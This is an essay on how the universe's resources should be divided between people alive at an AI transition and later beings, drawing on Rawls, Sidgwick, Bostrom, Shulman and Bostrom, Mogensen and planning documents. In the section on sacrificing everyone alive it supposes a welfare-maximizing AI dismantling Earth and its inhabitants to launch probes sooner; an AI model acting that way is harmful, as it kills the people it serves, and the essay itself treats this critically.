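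The American philosopher John Rawls wanted a contract that didn't reward power, so in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) the parties choose principles without knowing which generation they belong to. The resulting "just savings principle" requires each generation to save enough for the next to establish and maintain just institutions. Once those are secure, people need only preserve them and the resources they depend on. This would forbid living people from leaving their successors destitute, but it wouldn't necessarily give everyone the same number of galaxies. Gustafsson and Mogensen, in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, acknowledge that theories of this kind also face profound problems about justice between generations.

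Mutual advantage is more useful for predicting which agreements will last. A treaty is unlikely to survive if a strong party would be better off without it, however fair it is. Anyone who wants later beings to have a share must therefore persuade people who hold power now.

### Whose wishes an AI should follow

If an AI carried out humanity's wishes, its designers would have to decide who counts as humanity. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should first work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would then act where those wishes agreed. He would use the wishes of people alive today. This would give them the authority to decide, but not ownership.

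Yudkowsky expects there to be trillions of later people or more and doesn't think they matter less, but he says the living "carry the seed complexity" from which future values will grow. He also thinks a starting group that is too small is easier to correct than one that is too large. If most people would, on reflection, want to give chimpanzees a say, the AI could include them in the next round. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, adds that including all mammals from the start could be a disaster if their extrapolated wishes turned out to be very strange and they outvoted us.

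Arbital's other main reason is that people alive today can withdraw their support from an AI project that ignores them, while animals, aliens and the dead can't. "Everyone alive" is also a simple group to agree on without endless negotiation.

But babies and uncontacted tribes can't withdraw their support either, and Arbital includes them. It gives several reasons: ignoring powerless living people would make the designers jerks, these people will live in the future the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence, and including them keeps the boundary simple. The second reason applies equally to a child born the year after the AI starts work.

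A commenter on the page doubts that the boundary is so obvious. Rich people might want votes in proportion to influence, traditionalists might want to include the dead, and someone with many children might want to include future generations. The commenter also makes the good objection that equal votes are a strange way to prevent conflict, because they would drastically reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. Equal votes make more sense as a matter of fairness, but if the designers choose them for that reason, they need to explain why they shouldn't be fair to later beings too.

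A better reason to start with living people is that an AI can study their minds. It can't consult people who don't exist, and whoever chose which possible people to include could choose the result. But an AI could protect later beings' interests without giving them votes, much as a court protects a baby's.

Without such protection, later beings would depend on the goodwill of the voters. Yudkowsky worries that a selfish majority might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent sentient beings and torture them, since the rule would harm none of the people voting on it. Arbital suggests a check in three stages:

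1. The AI works out what everyone alive would want. The extrapolated wishes of the people who contributed to the project can approve or veto the result, but not change it.
2. If they veto it, the AI tries again, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that would ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power.
3. If they veto that as well, the AI shuts down.

This would prevent some atrocities, but only if the contributors cared about the victims. Arbital also gives weight to how strongly people want something, so a few people who hate cruelty to animals could outvote a majority that barely cares. The same rule might protect later beings from casual cruelty, but it would do less to get them a fair share of the galaxies, because the majority might want those very strongly for themselves.

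### Agreements made before AGI

Living people could also start dividing the universe before anyone knows who will control it. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) examines deals that people might make before artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Some deals are possible only while the outcome is uncertain, just as a homeowner can insure against lightning only before it strikes. These deals are an exception to the usual wisdom of putting off permanent decisions until we know more.

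In one of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob each expect to have either 100 units of resources or 10, with equal probability, depending on how rich society becomes. Annie cares only about the average amount she gets. Bob is cautious, and for him going from 10 to 100 is worth no more than going from 1 to 10. They agree that Bob will give Annie 30 units if society becomes very rich, and that she will give him 8 if it doesn't.

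| | If society becomes very rich | If it doesn't | Guaranteed amount they would value equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annie, no deal | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| Annie, with the deal | 130 | 2 | 66 |
| Bob, no deal | 100 | 10 | 31.6 |
| Bob, with the deal | 70 | 18 | 35.5 |

Both parties prefer the deal before they know how rich society will become, though one will end up paying the other. Once they know, the one who would have to pay has no reason to agree.

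Countries could insure each other in a similar way. Forethought imagines that the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining control of nearly everything, with 10,000 units going to the winner and 1 to the loser. If both are as cautious as Bob, each values that gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much rather take 5,000. If one side's chance rises to 99%, it will insist on at least 91% of the total. An early deal would therefore probably be more equal and better for both sides.

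Such a deal would be hard to keep because no higher authority could enforce it. Forethought suggests that the two countries could grow at the same pace and punish small violations before either could win outright, or jointly build an AI-controlled force to uphold the agreement. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a shorter version of the argument, objected that powerful parties have often broken their promises. In private deals, courts often won't enforce a promise to hand over income that someone may never receive.

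People might also sell their claims too cheaply. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen an equal voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Forethought proposes several safeguards against this kind of mistake:

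- People would have to pass a test showing that they understood a deal before they could enter it.
- Courts or a trusted AI could cancel a deal that was clearly unwise given what people knew at the time.
- Nobody could commit more than a fixed fraction, such as 10%, of their future resources.
- Rules could prevent owners from using what they gained to build weapons or seriously harm others.

Most of these safeguards protect people from their own bad bargains, but later beings aren't parties to the deals. Forethought's basic case for allowing such deals is that everyone involved expects to benefit and "nobody else is hurt". That is plausible for Annie and Bob, who only move resources between themselves, but much less so for two countries that divide the universe. Their deal could exclude everyone born later, along with the nearly four-fifths of living people who are citizens of neither country.

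Forethought also hopes that uncertainty will make early deals fairer, since nobody yet knows who will be powerful. But everyone negotiating already knows that they are alive, so this uncertainty gives them no selfish reason to provide for people who don't yet exist. Later beings would gain more from Forethought's suggestion that countries agree only on resources they could use within about 20 years and then negotiate again. Someone born in 2040 could take part in talks in 2060, though only with whatever bargaining power she had by then.

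## The case that date of birth gives no one a better claim

Everyone at such talks would have an advantage over a child born in 2300, simply because they were born first, and none of them earned it. Opponents of priority build an argument on this:

1. Nobody chooses or earns their date of birth.
2. A vastly unequal division of something nobody made needs a justification, such as what people did or what they need.
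3. A date of birth, by itself, shows neither.
4. Therefore a date of birth can't justify a vastly larger share.

Suppose a couple freeze two embryos. A clinic implants one early enough for the child to be alive at the AI transition, and the other thirty years later. The sisters have the same parents and may well have similar talents and needs. If the people alive at the transition own everything, the older sister gets whole galaxies and the younger gets whatever her sister chooses to give her.

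Mogensen, in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, quotes a version of this argument from the philosopher Simon Caney, who says that a person's place in time makes her no more deserving and her needs no more pressing. (The symbol in the title is the rate at which economists reduce the weight of later people's welfare.)

The argument rules out only claims based on date of birth, so someone could still have a claim based on bearing the risk. The younger sister could reply that she never had the chance to bear it, which is a reason to keep the reward proportionate but not to refuse it.

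The argument also doesn't prove that shares should be equal. In *Luck egalitarianism and non-overlapping generations*, Finneron-Burns cites Cynthia Stark's point that luck can produce equal holdings as easily as unequal ones, so removing the effects of luck wouldn't always lead to equality.

### Sidgwick, Ramsey and Parfit on time

Sidgwick (1907) defended temporal neutrality in *The Methods of Ethics*. He asked how far a utilitarian should consider the interests of posterity when they conflict with those of living people, and answered that the time at which a man exists "cannot affect the value of his happiness from a universal point of view". His one qualification was that our effects on later people, and even their existence, are less certain. He also thought it arbitrary to leave out the pleasure of any sentient being, so his view would cover digital minds if they can feel.

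The Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called it "ethically indefensible" to count later enjoyments for less than earlier ones, and blamed the practice on weak imagination. He then worked out how much a country should save if it didn't do this. He used "bliss" for the highest level of enjoyment that the economy could ever provide, and derived the rule

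savings × value of an extra pound spent = bliss − present enjoyment

In Ramsey's illustration, a family has an income of £500 and bliss is worth 8 units of enjoyment. If the family spends £200, it gets 3 units, and spending another pound would add a sixtieth of a unit. Saving the other £300 satisfies the rule, because 300 × 1/60 = 5 and 8 − 3 = 5. Ramsey admitted that £300 was far more than anyone would normally suggest saving.

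Governments still often discount the future by a fixed percentage a year. Parfit (1981) objected that "a mere difference in timing is in itself morally neutral". He pointed out that at 5% a year, effects on people's welfare next year count more than a thousand times as much as effects in 200 years.

Discounting future welfare gives absurd results over the distances between galaxies. The economist William Nordhaus discounts it at 1.5% a year in his work on climate policy. A probe would take at least 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda. At Nordhaus's rate, welfare there would be divided by a number with more than 16,000 digits, so everyone who ever lived there would together matter less than one stubbed toe today.

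Uncertainty about the future is a better reason for caution, but it doesn't grow by a fixed percentage each year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some predictions, such as that a certain resource will have run out, are safer about the distant future than the near one.

### Choosing without knowing one's generation

Non-utilitarians can be neutral about date of birth too. Rawls, the best-known critic of utilitarianism, held that there are no grounds for discounting future well-being merely because it is in the future. In what he calls the original position, the people agreeing to a social contract don't know their generation, wealth or talents. If 10¹⁶ people ever live, each of them has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being among the 8 billion alive at the transition. Hardly anyone would agree to a rule that gave those 8 billion everything at those odds.

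Rawls also excludes principles that name particular people or use a description rigged to fit only them. "The galaxies belong to whoever is alive at the AI transition" comes close to using such a description, since only one generation can meet it.

Deciding who takes part is harder. Rawls imagines people who all belong to one generation but don't know which. They know that they are contemporaries and that earlier generations have either saved for them or not. Nothing they agree on can change that, so if they are selfish, they lose nothing by voting to keep everything that is left. Rawls solved this by assuming that they care about their descendants, which comes close to assuming the answer. They could instead choose a rule that they would want every earlier generation to have followed too.

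If everyone who will ever live takes part in choosing the rule, the problem is that the rule affects how many people live. Suppose one rule leads to 10 billion people with a welfare of 100 each, and another to 10¹⁶ people with a welfare of 1 each. Someone who is certain to exist prefers the first rule, because she gets 100 instead of 1. She might even want the living to take every galaxy and have no children, since she would then be sure to be one of the owners.

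The preference reverses if all possible people take part, because most of them will never exist. If never existing counts as zero (which is disputed), each person's prospects depend on total welfare. The first rule produces 10¹² units and the second 10¹⁶, so each person's prospects are 10,000 times better under the second. Rawls thought a meeting of all possible people stretched the imagination too far. The original position therefore counts strongly against exclusive ownership if the number of later people is fixed, but its implications are much less clear if the living can decide how many there will be.

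### What neutral theories ask for

A theory that ignores dates still needs a rule for dividing things. Meyer and Roser, in *Enough for the Future*, compare several, which can be set beside the utilitarian rule:

- Utilitarians want the greatest total welfare, whoever gets it.
- Strict egalitarians object to some people having less than others, even if everyone is well off. They can mean either less welfare or fewer resources.
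- On the priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off the person who gets it is, the larger it is and the more people receive it.
- Sufficientarians want everyone to have enough, and don't mind inequality above that level. In the strong version, people who have less than enough take absolute priority over those who have more.

Suppose Ruth is alive at the transition and Kai is a digital mind created a century later. They have 100 stars to divide, and nobody else will ever exist. Each star would give Ruth one unit of welfare or Kai four, because Kai is more efficient.

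| Rule | Ruth's stars | Kai's stars | Ruth's welfare | Kai's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total welfare | 0 | 100 | 0 | 400 |
| Enough for everyone (40 units), then the greatest total | 40 | 60 | 40 | 240 |
| Equal resources | 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Priority to the worse off | 67 | 33 | 67 | 133 |
| Equal welfare | 80 | 20 | 80 | 80 |

(The priority row assumes that benefits to a person matter a quarter as much once her welfare has doubled.)

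None of these rules depends on who was born first, yet Ruth's share ranges from nothing to four fifths of the stars. If Ruth were the efficient one, maximizing the total would require giving her everything. Temporal neutrality therefore doesn't settle how much living people should get. It only requires that any difference between their share and that of later beings be based on something other than date of birth.

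Strict equality faces the "levelling-down" objection. It implies that if Kai had more welfare than Ruth and nothing could help her, destroying some of his stars would make things better in one respect, even though nobody would benefit. The priority view avoids this objection because it never counts a loss to Kai as an improvement.

Richard Arneson and others raise a different objection to sufficiency, that any line between enough and not enough is arbitrary. Yet on the strong version, a tiny benefit to someone just below the line would outweigh a huge one to people just above it. Meyer and Roser think the priority view may be right among people who live at the same time, but they prefer strong sufficientarianism between generations, partly because a threshold offers a way round the non-identity problem.

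Having enough can mean more than bare survival. Meyer and Roser leave open how high the threshold should be, though its height greatly affects whether a few stars would meet it. They suggest basing it on the difference between needs and wishes. If a later person needs a star to live well and a living person only wishes for it, the later person should usually get it.

### Total welfare and *Astronomical Waste*

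*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) makes the best-known case for maximizing total welfare across the universe. Bostrom begins with stars that are now heating and lighting empty space, and asks how many people their energy could support.

The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10¹³ stars. By one estimate, a computer powered by a single star could perform 10⁴² operations a second. Simulating a human brain takes perhaps 10¹⁷ operations a second, so each star could power 10²⁵ simulated minds, or 10³⁸ across the supercluster. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10³⁸ potential lives. Even if only biological humans count, and a star supports just 10 billion of them, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

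Bostrom concludes from this that a utilitarian should put safety far ahead of speed, although the argument seems to favor hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people could realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades. Reducing the risk of never settling the stars by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

The paper is about delay and risk, not ownership, but its reasoning bears on who should get the universe's resources. The 8 billion people alive at the transition would be less than a trillionth of even the 10²³ biological humans the supercluster could support at once. If digital minds are as happy as humans and need far less energy, maximizing total happiness would leave very little for humans of any generation.

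Bostrom says his conclusion doesn't require strict utilitarianism. It also follows if welfare includes friendship, beauty and good character, or if variety matters as well as quantity, provided a significant part of what is good keeps adding up as the population grows. Someone who rejects that condition can be as neutral about time as Bostrom and still reach a very different conclusion.

### Equal shares of 10²¹ stars

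Equal division gives each person a definite amount only once we know how many people there will be. Suppose there are 10 billion reachable galaxies with 100 billion stars each, or 10²¹ stars in total.

| People who ever share the stars | Each person's share | Total for the 8 billion alive at the transition |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 125 billion stars | All 10 billion galaxies |
| 10¹² | 1 billion stars | 80 million galaxies |
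| 10¹⁶ | 100,000 stars | 8,000 galaxies |
| 10³⁰ | A billionth of a star | Eight stars |

A person with a billionth of a Sun-like star would not be poor, since that share of the star's light is about twice the sunlight that falls on the whole Earth.

The range matters more than any single row, because nobody can say whether 10¹⁶ or 10³⁰ people is closer to the truth, and the larger figure makes everyone's share 100 trillion times smaller. Living people would also have some control over how many people come to exist. Equal shares would give them a selfish reason to keep that number small, since each person they prevented from existing would leave more for them.

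Sidgwick argued that, strictly speaking, a utilitarian should want the population to grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is as large as possible, even if the average falls. Two people could therefore agree about temporal neutrality but disagree about whether the universe should contain billions of people or 10³⁰.

### Favouring oneself and one's contemporaries

Mogensen thinks Caney's argument from arbitrariness doesn't account for partiality. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but doesn't think other people have a lower moral status. Living people might likewise be entitled to care more about one another than about people born in a million years, without believing that those people are worth less.

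Kinship is the most plausible source of such partiality. Parents may favour their children over strangers and, to a lesser degree, their grandchildren, so concern could reasonably fade as the generations pass. Mogensen extends this to humanity as a whole with an example. Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a stranger are drowning, and the two mothers can save exactly two of them, but only by working together. Neither woman has a special tie to the other's child, but together they have most reason to save their own two children. Living people acting together might likewise have reason to put the next generation ahead of later ones.

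Mogensen also argues that this partiality has a limit. Our descendants shouldn't count for less than strangers, so we may put one of ourselves ahead of 1,000 distant descendants only if we would also do so for 1,000 living strangers. Discounting at Nordhaus's rate of 1.5% a year would make one living person count as much as 1,710 descendants 500 years from now, which Mogensen finds excessive. He suggests never giving later people a weight below 1/500.

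He is writing about public investment, but the figure can be applied to galaxies. If shares are again proportional to weights and 10¹⁶ people ever live, each living person would get about 50 million stars instead of 100,000, and the living together would get about 0.04% of the total. So even fairly extreme partiality supports a larger than equal share but not one close to exclusive ownership, unless few people ever live.

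Kinship also doesn't divide people by whether they were born before the transition. Most parents would put a daughter born after it ahead of a stranger born before it. Mogensen considers whether living at the same moment in history could create a bond like the one between soldiers who fought in the same war, and he thinks any such bond would be very weak. A generation that had survived a serious risk of extinction together might feel a stronger bond, but that wouldn't give its members a prior claim to the universe's resources, just as soldiers' loyalty to one another doesn't entitle them to everything they captured.

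Being allowed to favour someone is also different from that person having a claim. Mogensen holds that people may put their own welfare ahead of their descendants' but don't have to. A mother may spend her savings on her son, but if she is the judge in a dispute over an estate, she can't award it to him on the grounds that he is her son. People who divide unowned galaxies on everyone's behalf are much more like the judge.

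Ramsey may have drawn a similar distinction. In an after-dinner talk to a Cambridge society, he seemed to give the future less weight than he did in his published paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) reports the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that the talk was about Ramsey's personal attitude, while the paper was about what a society should do.

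### Whether later people have a lower status for now

*Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future* (Floris 2026) defends a stronger priority for living people. Floris thinks that future people already have rights against us because they are "expected persons", people who are likely enough to exist. But he thinks being an expected person matters only because being an actual person does. He concludes that living people have a higher moral status than future people, who will become their equals once they exist.

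The practical effect is limited. Floris thinks it would be wrong to let climate change devastate people in two thousand years for the sake of trivial benefits now. But if the same money could feed living people who would otherwise go hungry, and the interests on both sides were equally important, the living should come first. By the same reasoning, a living person who needed a star to survive would come before a later person who needed it just as much, but a living person who wanted a second galaxy would have no such priority.

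If we care about expected persons because of the people they will become, it is doubtful that they therefore matter less. Their becoming those people seems an equally good reason to give their future suffering its full weight. And a permanent division of the stars would affect later beings mainly during their lives, when even Floris regards them as everyone's equals.

### Bad luck and people who coexist

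The argument from arbitrariness resembles luck egalitarianism, the view that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through bad luck. Finneron-Burns thinks this view should apply only among people alive at the same time, and doubts that it makes sense between generations that never meet.

One of Finneron-Burns's reasons is that bad luck seems to require a better alternative. A farmer whose land gets no rain is unlucky because rain might have fallen on it. But the people in a poor later generation could never have been richer, because the changes that would have made their generation richer would have led to different people being born (the non-identity problem). Someone could instead count any disadvantage a person isn't responsible for as bad luck. Finneron-Burns replies that this doesn't explain why having less than another generation is a disadvantage if everyone in both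 lives very well.

Her other reason is that inequality between people who lived centuries apart doesn't do the harm it does among people who live together. When people live together, large differences in wealth allow some to dominate others, and can damage self-respect and democracy. An earlier generation does have power over a later one, but only because it comes first, and dividing resources equally wouldn't remove that power.

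This is a good objection to demanding equality with the ancient Romans, but it does little to defend permanent ownership of the universe. If people live for 1,400 years, a woman born in 2300 will have to accept whatever terms owners born in 1990 set for a place to live. Finneron-Burns thinks equality should prevent this kind of domination, and restricting equality to people who coexist would not exclude the woman. She would still be protected if the first owners died, because their heirs would be her contemporaries.

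### Equal weight and equal property

A defender of the living could accept that everyone counts equally and still deny that everyone should own the same amount. A doctor should take each patient's pain equally seriously, but that doesn't entitle her patients to shares of her house. Sidgwick similarly thinks equality concerns happiness, not the means to it. A utilitarian should give a resource to whoever would benefit more from it, however unequal people's property becomes.

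So temporal neutrality doesn't automatically entitle a person born in 2300 to an equal number of stars. It also leaves living people's houses and savings largely untouched, since a neutral theory can include good reasons to respect what people have built, bought or received as gifts. But the doctor's house is a poor comparison for the galaxies, because nobody has built or bought a distant galaxy and there are no existing titles to protect when people first divide them.

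A rule that doesn't mention dates can still favor people born earlier. The defender might reply that neutrality requires the same rules for everyone, not the same results, and that "whoever claims a galaxy first may keep it" is such a rule. But if the living can quickly claim every galaxy, nothing will be left for people born later to claim.

### Sacrificing everyone alive

Impartiality has a more frightening implication if it means maximizing total welfare. By Bostrom's higher estimate, each second of delay in settling the supercluster means about 10²⁹ fewer lives, so a delay of less than 10⁻¹⁹ seconds loses as many lives as killing eight billion people. If an AI with this goal could launch its probes very slightly sooner by taking apart the Earth, with everybody on it, it would have no reason not to, and doing so wouldn't be a malfunction.

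Giving later people somewhat less weight doesn't rule out excessive sacrifice by living people. If 10¹⁶ later people each count for 1/500 of a living person, together they still outweigh the living by 2,500 to one. Mogensen accepts that partiality based on kinship doesn't by itself rule out such sacrifice. A steep enough discount rate would, but it would also allow living people to ruin the lives of everyone in the distant future for a minor convenience.

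Bostrom's conclusion about safety provides a partial answer. A utilitarian should care far more about whether settlement happens than about when, so she shouldn't take even a small risk to save time, and an AI willing to kill its makers is not safe. But the same reasoning would favour killing everyone if that made successful settlement even slightly more likely.

Sidgwick offers utilitarians another reply, which is that they should generally follow ordinary morality because it contains long experience of what makes people happy. Someone who breaks an accepted rule may have misjudged the consequences, and her example weakens other rules too, because it is easier to destroy a moral habit than to create one. A civilization that began by killing its founders would set a bad example, since its new members would know that they too could be killed whenever something more valuable came along. But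 Sidgwick treats these as drawbacks to weigh against the benefits, and they might not outweigh 10²⁹ lives a second.

The more secure answer keeps neutrality about date of birth but gives up maximizing the total. If everyone, whenever they live, has a right not to be killed for other people's benefit, that right protects the living as well as later people. Rawls's theory limits how much any generation has to save for its successors, however much those successors would gain. Strong sufficientarianism forbids leaving some people with less than enough to make well-off people richer, though it might still demand a great deal of the living if many later people would otherwise have less than enough.

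Sharing the galaxies would require a much smaller sacrifice from living people than Ramsey's rule, under which a family has to save £300 out of £500. Nobody yet depends on other galaxies, so a person who received 100,000 stars instead of 125 billion would lose nothing she already had. Equal shares would become dangerous only if the population grew so large that a share could no longer keep a human alive. An impartial theory would then need either a guaranteed minimum or a limit on how many minds anyone could create.

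## A generous share for everyone alive, and the rest for other purposes

Guaranteeing each living person at least one star would take almost nothing from later beings, and most people would struggle to think of a use for even one. This suggests a compromise in which everyone alive at the transition gets far more than anyone has today, and nearly all the rest goes to later beings or to some impartial purpose, such as creating as much happiness as possible.

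How much the living would lose under this compromise depends on what they want. A preference is satiable if a limited amount of resources can satisfy it almost fully. If most people's preferences are satiable, the compromise gives them nearly everything they could want from the universe.

### How far one star goes

Under exclusive ownership, each living person would get 125 billion stars. Getting only one star instead would be a smaller loss the more quickly extra stars decline in value.

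If a person's preferences are linear, each additional star is worth as much to her as the one before. Someone who wants to fill as many stars as possible with happy minds may have linear preferences. To her, one star is worth eight trillionths as much as 125 billion stars.

If a person's preferences are logarithmic, each doubling of her resources benefits her equally. A person in a rich country uses roughly 10 kilowatts, counting her share of industry and transport. Going from that to the Sun's entire output takes about 75 doublings, and going from there to the output of 125 billion Suns takes another 37. One star therefore provides 75/112 of the possible gain, or about 67%.

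Bounded preferences have a ceiling. A simple version gives a person with *x* units of resources a satisfaction of

*x* / (*x* + *h*)

where *h* is the amount that would satisfy half her wants. If *h* is a thousand times her present energy use, she could hardly tell one star from 125 billion. But a ceiling can also be very high. If *h* is a million stars, a single star does almost nothing for her.

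The table shows what fraction of the benefit of 125 billion stars a person would get from one star and from 12.5 million stars. Each living person would have 12.5 million stars if together they kept 0.01% of the total.

| Preferences | One star each | 12.5 million stars each |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Eight trillionths | 0.01% |
| Logarithmic | 67% | 88% |
| Bounded, half satisfied by 1,000 times today's energy use | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
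| Bounded, half satisfied by a million stars | 0.0001% | 93% |

Logarithmic preferences are harder to satisfy than they seem. Living people would need about 2% of all the stars to get 95% of the possible gain, and 46% to get 99%. The compromise suits people who would settle for 90% of the possible gain, but not those who insist on nearly all of it.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets and democracy for the far future, point out that even bounded preferences may approach their limit without ever reaching it. A woman with everything she needs could still prefer two galaxies to one and bargain hard for the second. Satiability means that she would lose little by not getting it, which is different from not wanting it. (Extra years of life, or copies of oneself, might also make people much harder to satisfy.)

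### Shulman and Bostrom's three policies

The best-known version of the compromise divides resources between humans and digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) discusses "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. A digital mind might need very little energy, think thousands of times faster than a human, or feel pleasures that no human brain can produce. If such minds existed, simply maximizing welfare would mean giving them everything and letting humanity perish once it was no longer useful.

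Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

- (A) Humans get 100% of resources.
- (B) Super-beneficiaries get 100%.
- (C) Super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

To a utilitarian, C is about 99.99% as good as B. To an ordinary human, they suggest, C may be "90+%" as desirable as A, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. They don't derive this figure, but it is close to the 88% that logarithmic preferences give when 8 billion people share the 0.01%. The 90% figure is far too high for anyone with linear preferences.

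They recommend making C more likely at the expense of both A and B, because we might be wrong about morality, people disagree about it, and compromise makes sense both in game theory and as practical politics. If A and B are equally likely to win a contest for control, supporters of each should take C instead. A human who values A at 100, C at 90 and B at nothing can expect 50 from the contest and 90 from the compromise. A utilitarian who values B at 100 and A at almost nothing can expect about 50 from the contest and 99.99 from the compromise.

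But the utilitarian's reason disappears if she is sure to win. By Bostrom's estimate of 10²⁵ simulated minds per star, the human 0.01% could support 10⁴² of them. That many happy lives would give someone who wanted to maximize happiness a reason to take the share back as soon as she safely could.

Shulman and Bostrom think it is much easier to describe a future in which humans and digital minds both do very well than to set up an arrangement that keeps one group from trampling the other later. They suggest creating digital minds so that a large majority want to uphold the arrangement, though they ask whether it is objectionable to design minds so that they will consent. They think a protected human share could be defensible even if it isn't ideal, and compare it to the support societies give to minorities with expensive needs, including the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

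A fixed share would protect humans better than paying everyone the same income. If digital minds could copy themselves freely and every copy were entitled to an equal income, that income would soon fall below what a human needs to survive. What humans get from a fixed share would not depend on the number of digital minds.

But policy C's human share also covers humans born after the transition. If 10¹⁶ humans eventually shared the 0.01%, each would get ten stars instead of 12.5 million. To make C a compromise between living people and later beings, we would have to reserve the 0.01% for people alive at the transition and let humans born later share the rest with digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom don't argue for that, and their reasons for protecting humans from far more numerous digital minds apply equally to humans born in 2300.

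### Why bigger gains make agreement easier

A compromise also needs the consent of people who could try to take more. In a talk called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) considers what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources. He argues that fighting over them might come to seem silly, because cooperation would be a safer way to become much better off. A later article with the same title works through the argument with two rivals. We can suppose that each starts with half of the world's resources.

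If the total is fixed, one side can gain only at the other's expense. If it grows, both can gain, and with logarithmic preferences the advantage of grabbing a bigger share shrinks relative to what each side would get anyway. The last column below shows the probability of success at which trying to grab 90% is as good as an equal split, assuming a failed attempt leaves the aggressor with only what it had at the start.

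| Growth in total resources | Equal split | 90% share | 10% share | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No change | 1.8 times as much | A fifth as much | 0% |
| 50% | 1.5 times as much | 2.7 times as much | Less than a third as much | 41% |
| 1,000-fold | 1,000 times as much | 1,800 times as much | 200 times as much | 92% |

A war that destroyed what the aggressor already had would make the gamble even worse. But with linear preferences, the required chance in the last row is only 56%, and further growth does not raise it. The argument therefore depends on diminishing returns at least as much as on growth.

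The article also argues that people judge future gains from their present position. Under logarithmic preferences, a rise from $100,000 a year to $200,000 is worth as much as a rise from $100 million to $200 million. But someone living on $100,000 a year who is about to receive a fortune would probably care much less about whether it was $100 million or $200 million than about doubling her present income. She might see things differently once she was used to being rich. This is a good reason to agree on shares before the transition, while a single galaxy still seems like an absurd amount.

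Abundance can't satisfy every want. Two people can't both be the richest person in the universe, and the article concedes that the desire for power over others remains a problem. Later beings can't fight for a share, so abundance helps them only by reducing what the living would lose by being generous to them.

### The division of galaxies in *AI 2040*

The most detailed plan for dividing galaxies is in *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. It is a recommendation for how the transition should go rather than a prediction. In its scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040.

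In the scenario, people become rich long before anyone distributes the stars. Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of it, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that everyone receives a citizen's dividend, which rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. The team moved its ideas about space to an epilogue and a supplement because it worried that mentioning galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington.

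A critic who would be grateful for a future as good as Plan A describes the scheme this way:

- Living people receive claims to space resources, which the plan distributes broadly.
- They may sell these claims for assets on Earth. The supplement considers making them wait before they can sell, but calls this somewhat paternalistic.
- A tenth of the resources goes to people who behaved altruistically.
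- The supplement also considers releasing resources in stages over many centuries.

In the epilogue, some people buy up other people's galaxies, which creates a lasting underclass whose members are still rich by today's standards.

The plan gives living people much more than a minimum, instead of giving them a small share and reserving the rest. It relies on people who don't want galaxies to sell them to people who do, so whether later beings get anything from those galaxies depends on the buyers.

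The tenth for altruists might go to better purposes if generous people stay generous, but the critic thinks it would be unusually easy to game. Suppose a million people qualified for a tenth of 20 billion galaxies, and everyone alive shared the rest equally. Each altruist would get 2,000 extra galaxies, while everyone else would get two and a quarter. People would have a strong incentive to look altruistic until the judging was over. But a reward that encouraged people to give money away and behave responsibly during the transition might do some good even if their motives were selfish.

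### What a galaxy might sell for

Galaxies might be cheap. By one 2026 estimate, an average galaxy would cost between $250 and $25,000 invested in the stock market today, though the author has little confidence in that figure.

The upper figure is the average price if buyers spent all the world's assets, about $500 trillion, on 20 billion galaxies, which comes to $25,000 each. (Counting only the $260 trillion that people can readily invest gives $13,000.) The lower figure reflects political risk. If galaxies sold for less than $250 each, or 1% of the world's assets in total, whoever was in power a thousand years later would probably declare the sale unfair and reverse it, or shoot down the owners' probes. Between these limits, the price depends on how many people want a galaxy they may not reach for billions of years. Some would value it almost as much as a nearby one, while people content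 with life on Earth might not value either.

The estimate assumes that property survives the transition and that ordinary people can invest in assets that grow as fast as the whole economy. Both assumptions are doubtful. New companies, or AIs, could build the industries that matter and leave today's shareholders with a tiny fraction of the total. Also, probes sent to many distant galaxies could never contact Earth after arriving, because the expansion of space will have put it out of reach by then. Buyers who wanted to keep in touch would pay less for those galaxies.

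If the estimate is roughly right, a living person's two and a half galaxies would sell for the equivalent of $625 to $62,500 today. Selling might be sensible, since the owner would never visit the galaxies and could invest the money. *Open Thread 415*, a post on Alexander's blog, notes that $25,000 in the stock market would become $2.5 million after 100-fold economic growth. If the economy grew a million-fold, even $625 would become $625 million.

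But $625 million in that economy would be as small a share of the world's wealth as $625 is now. At $250 each, all the galaxies would cost $5 trillion, so fifty people with $100 billion each could buy them all if nobody outbid them. The girl in Azerbaijan, who may have no savings to invest, could well be among the first to sell.

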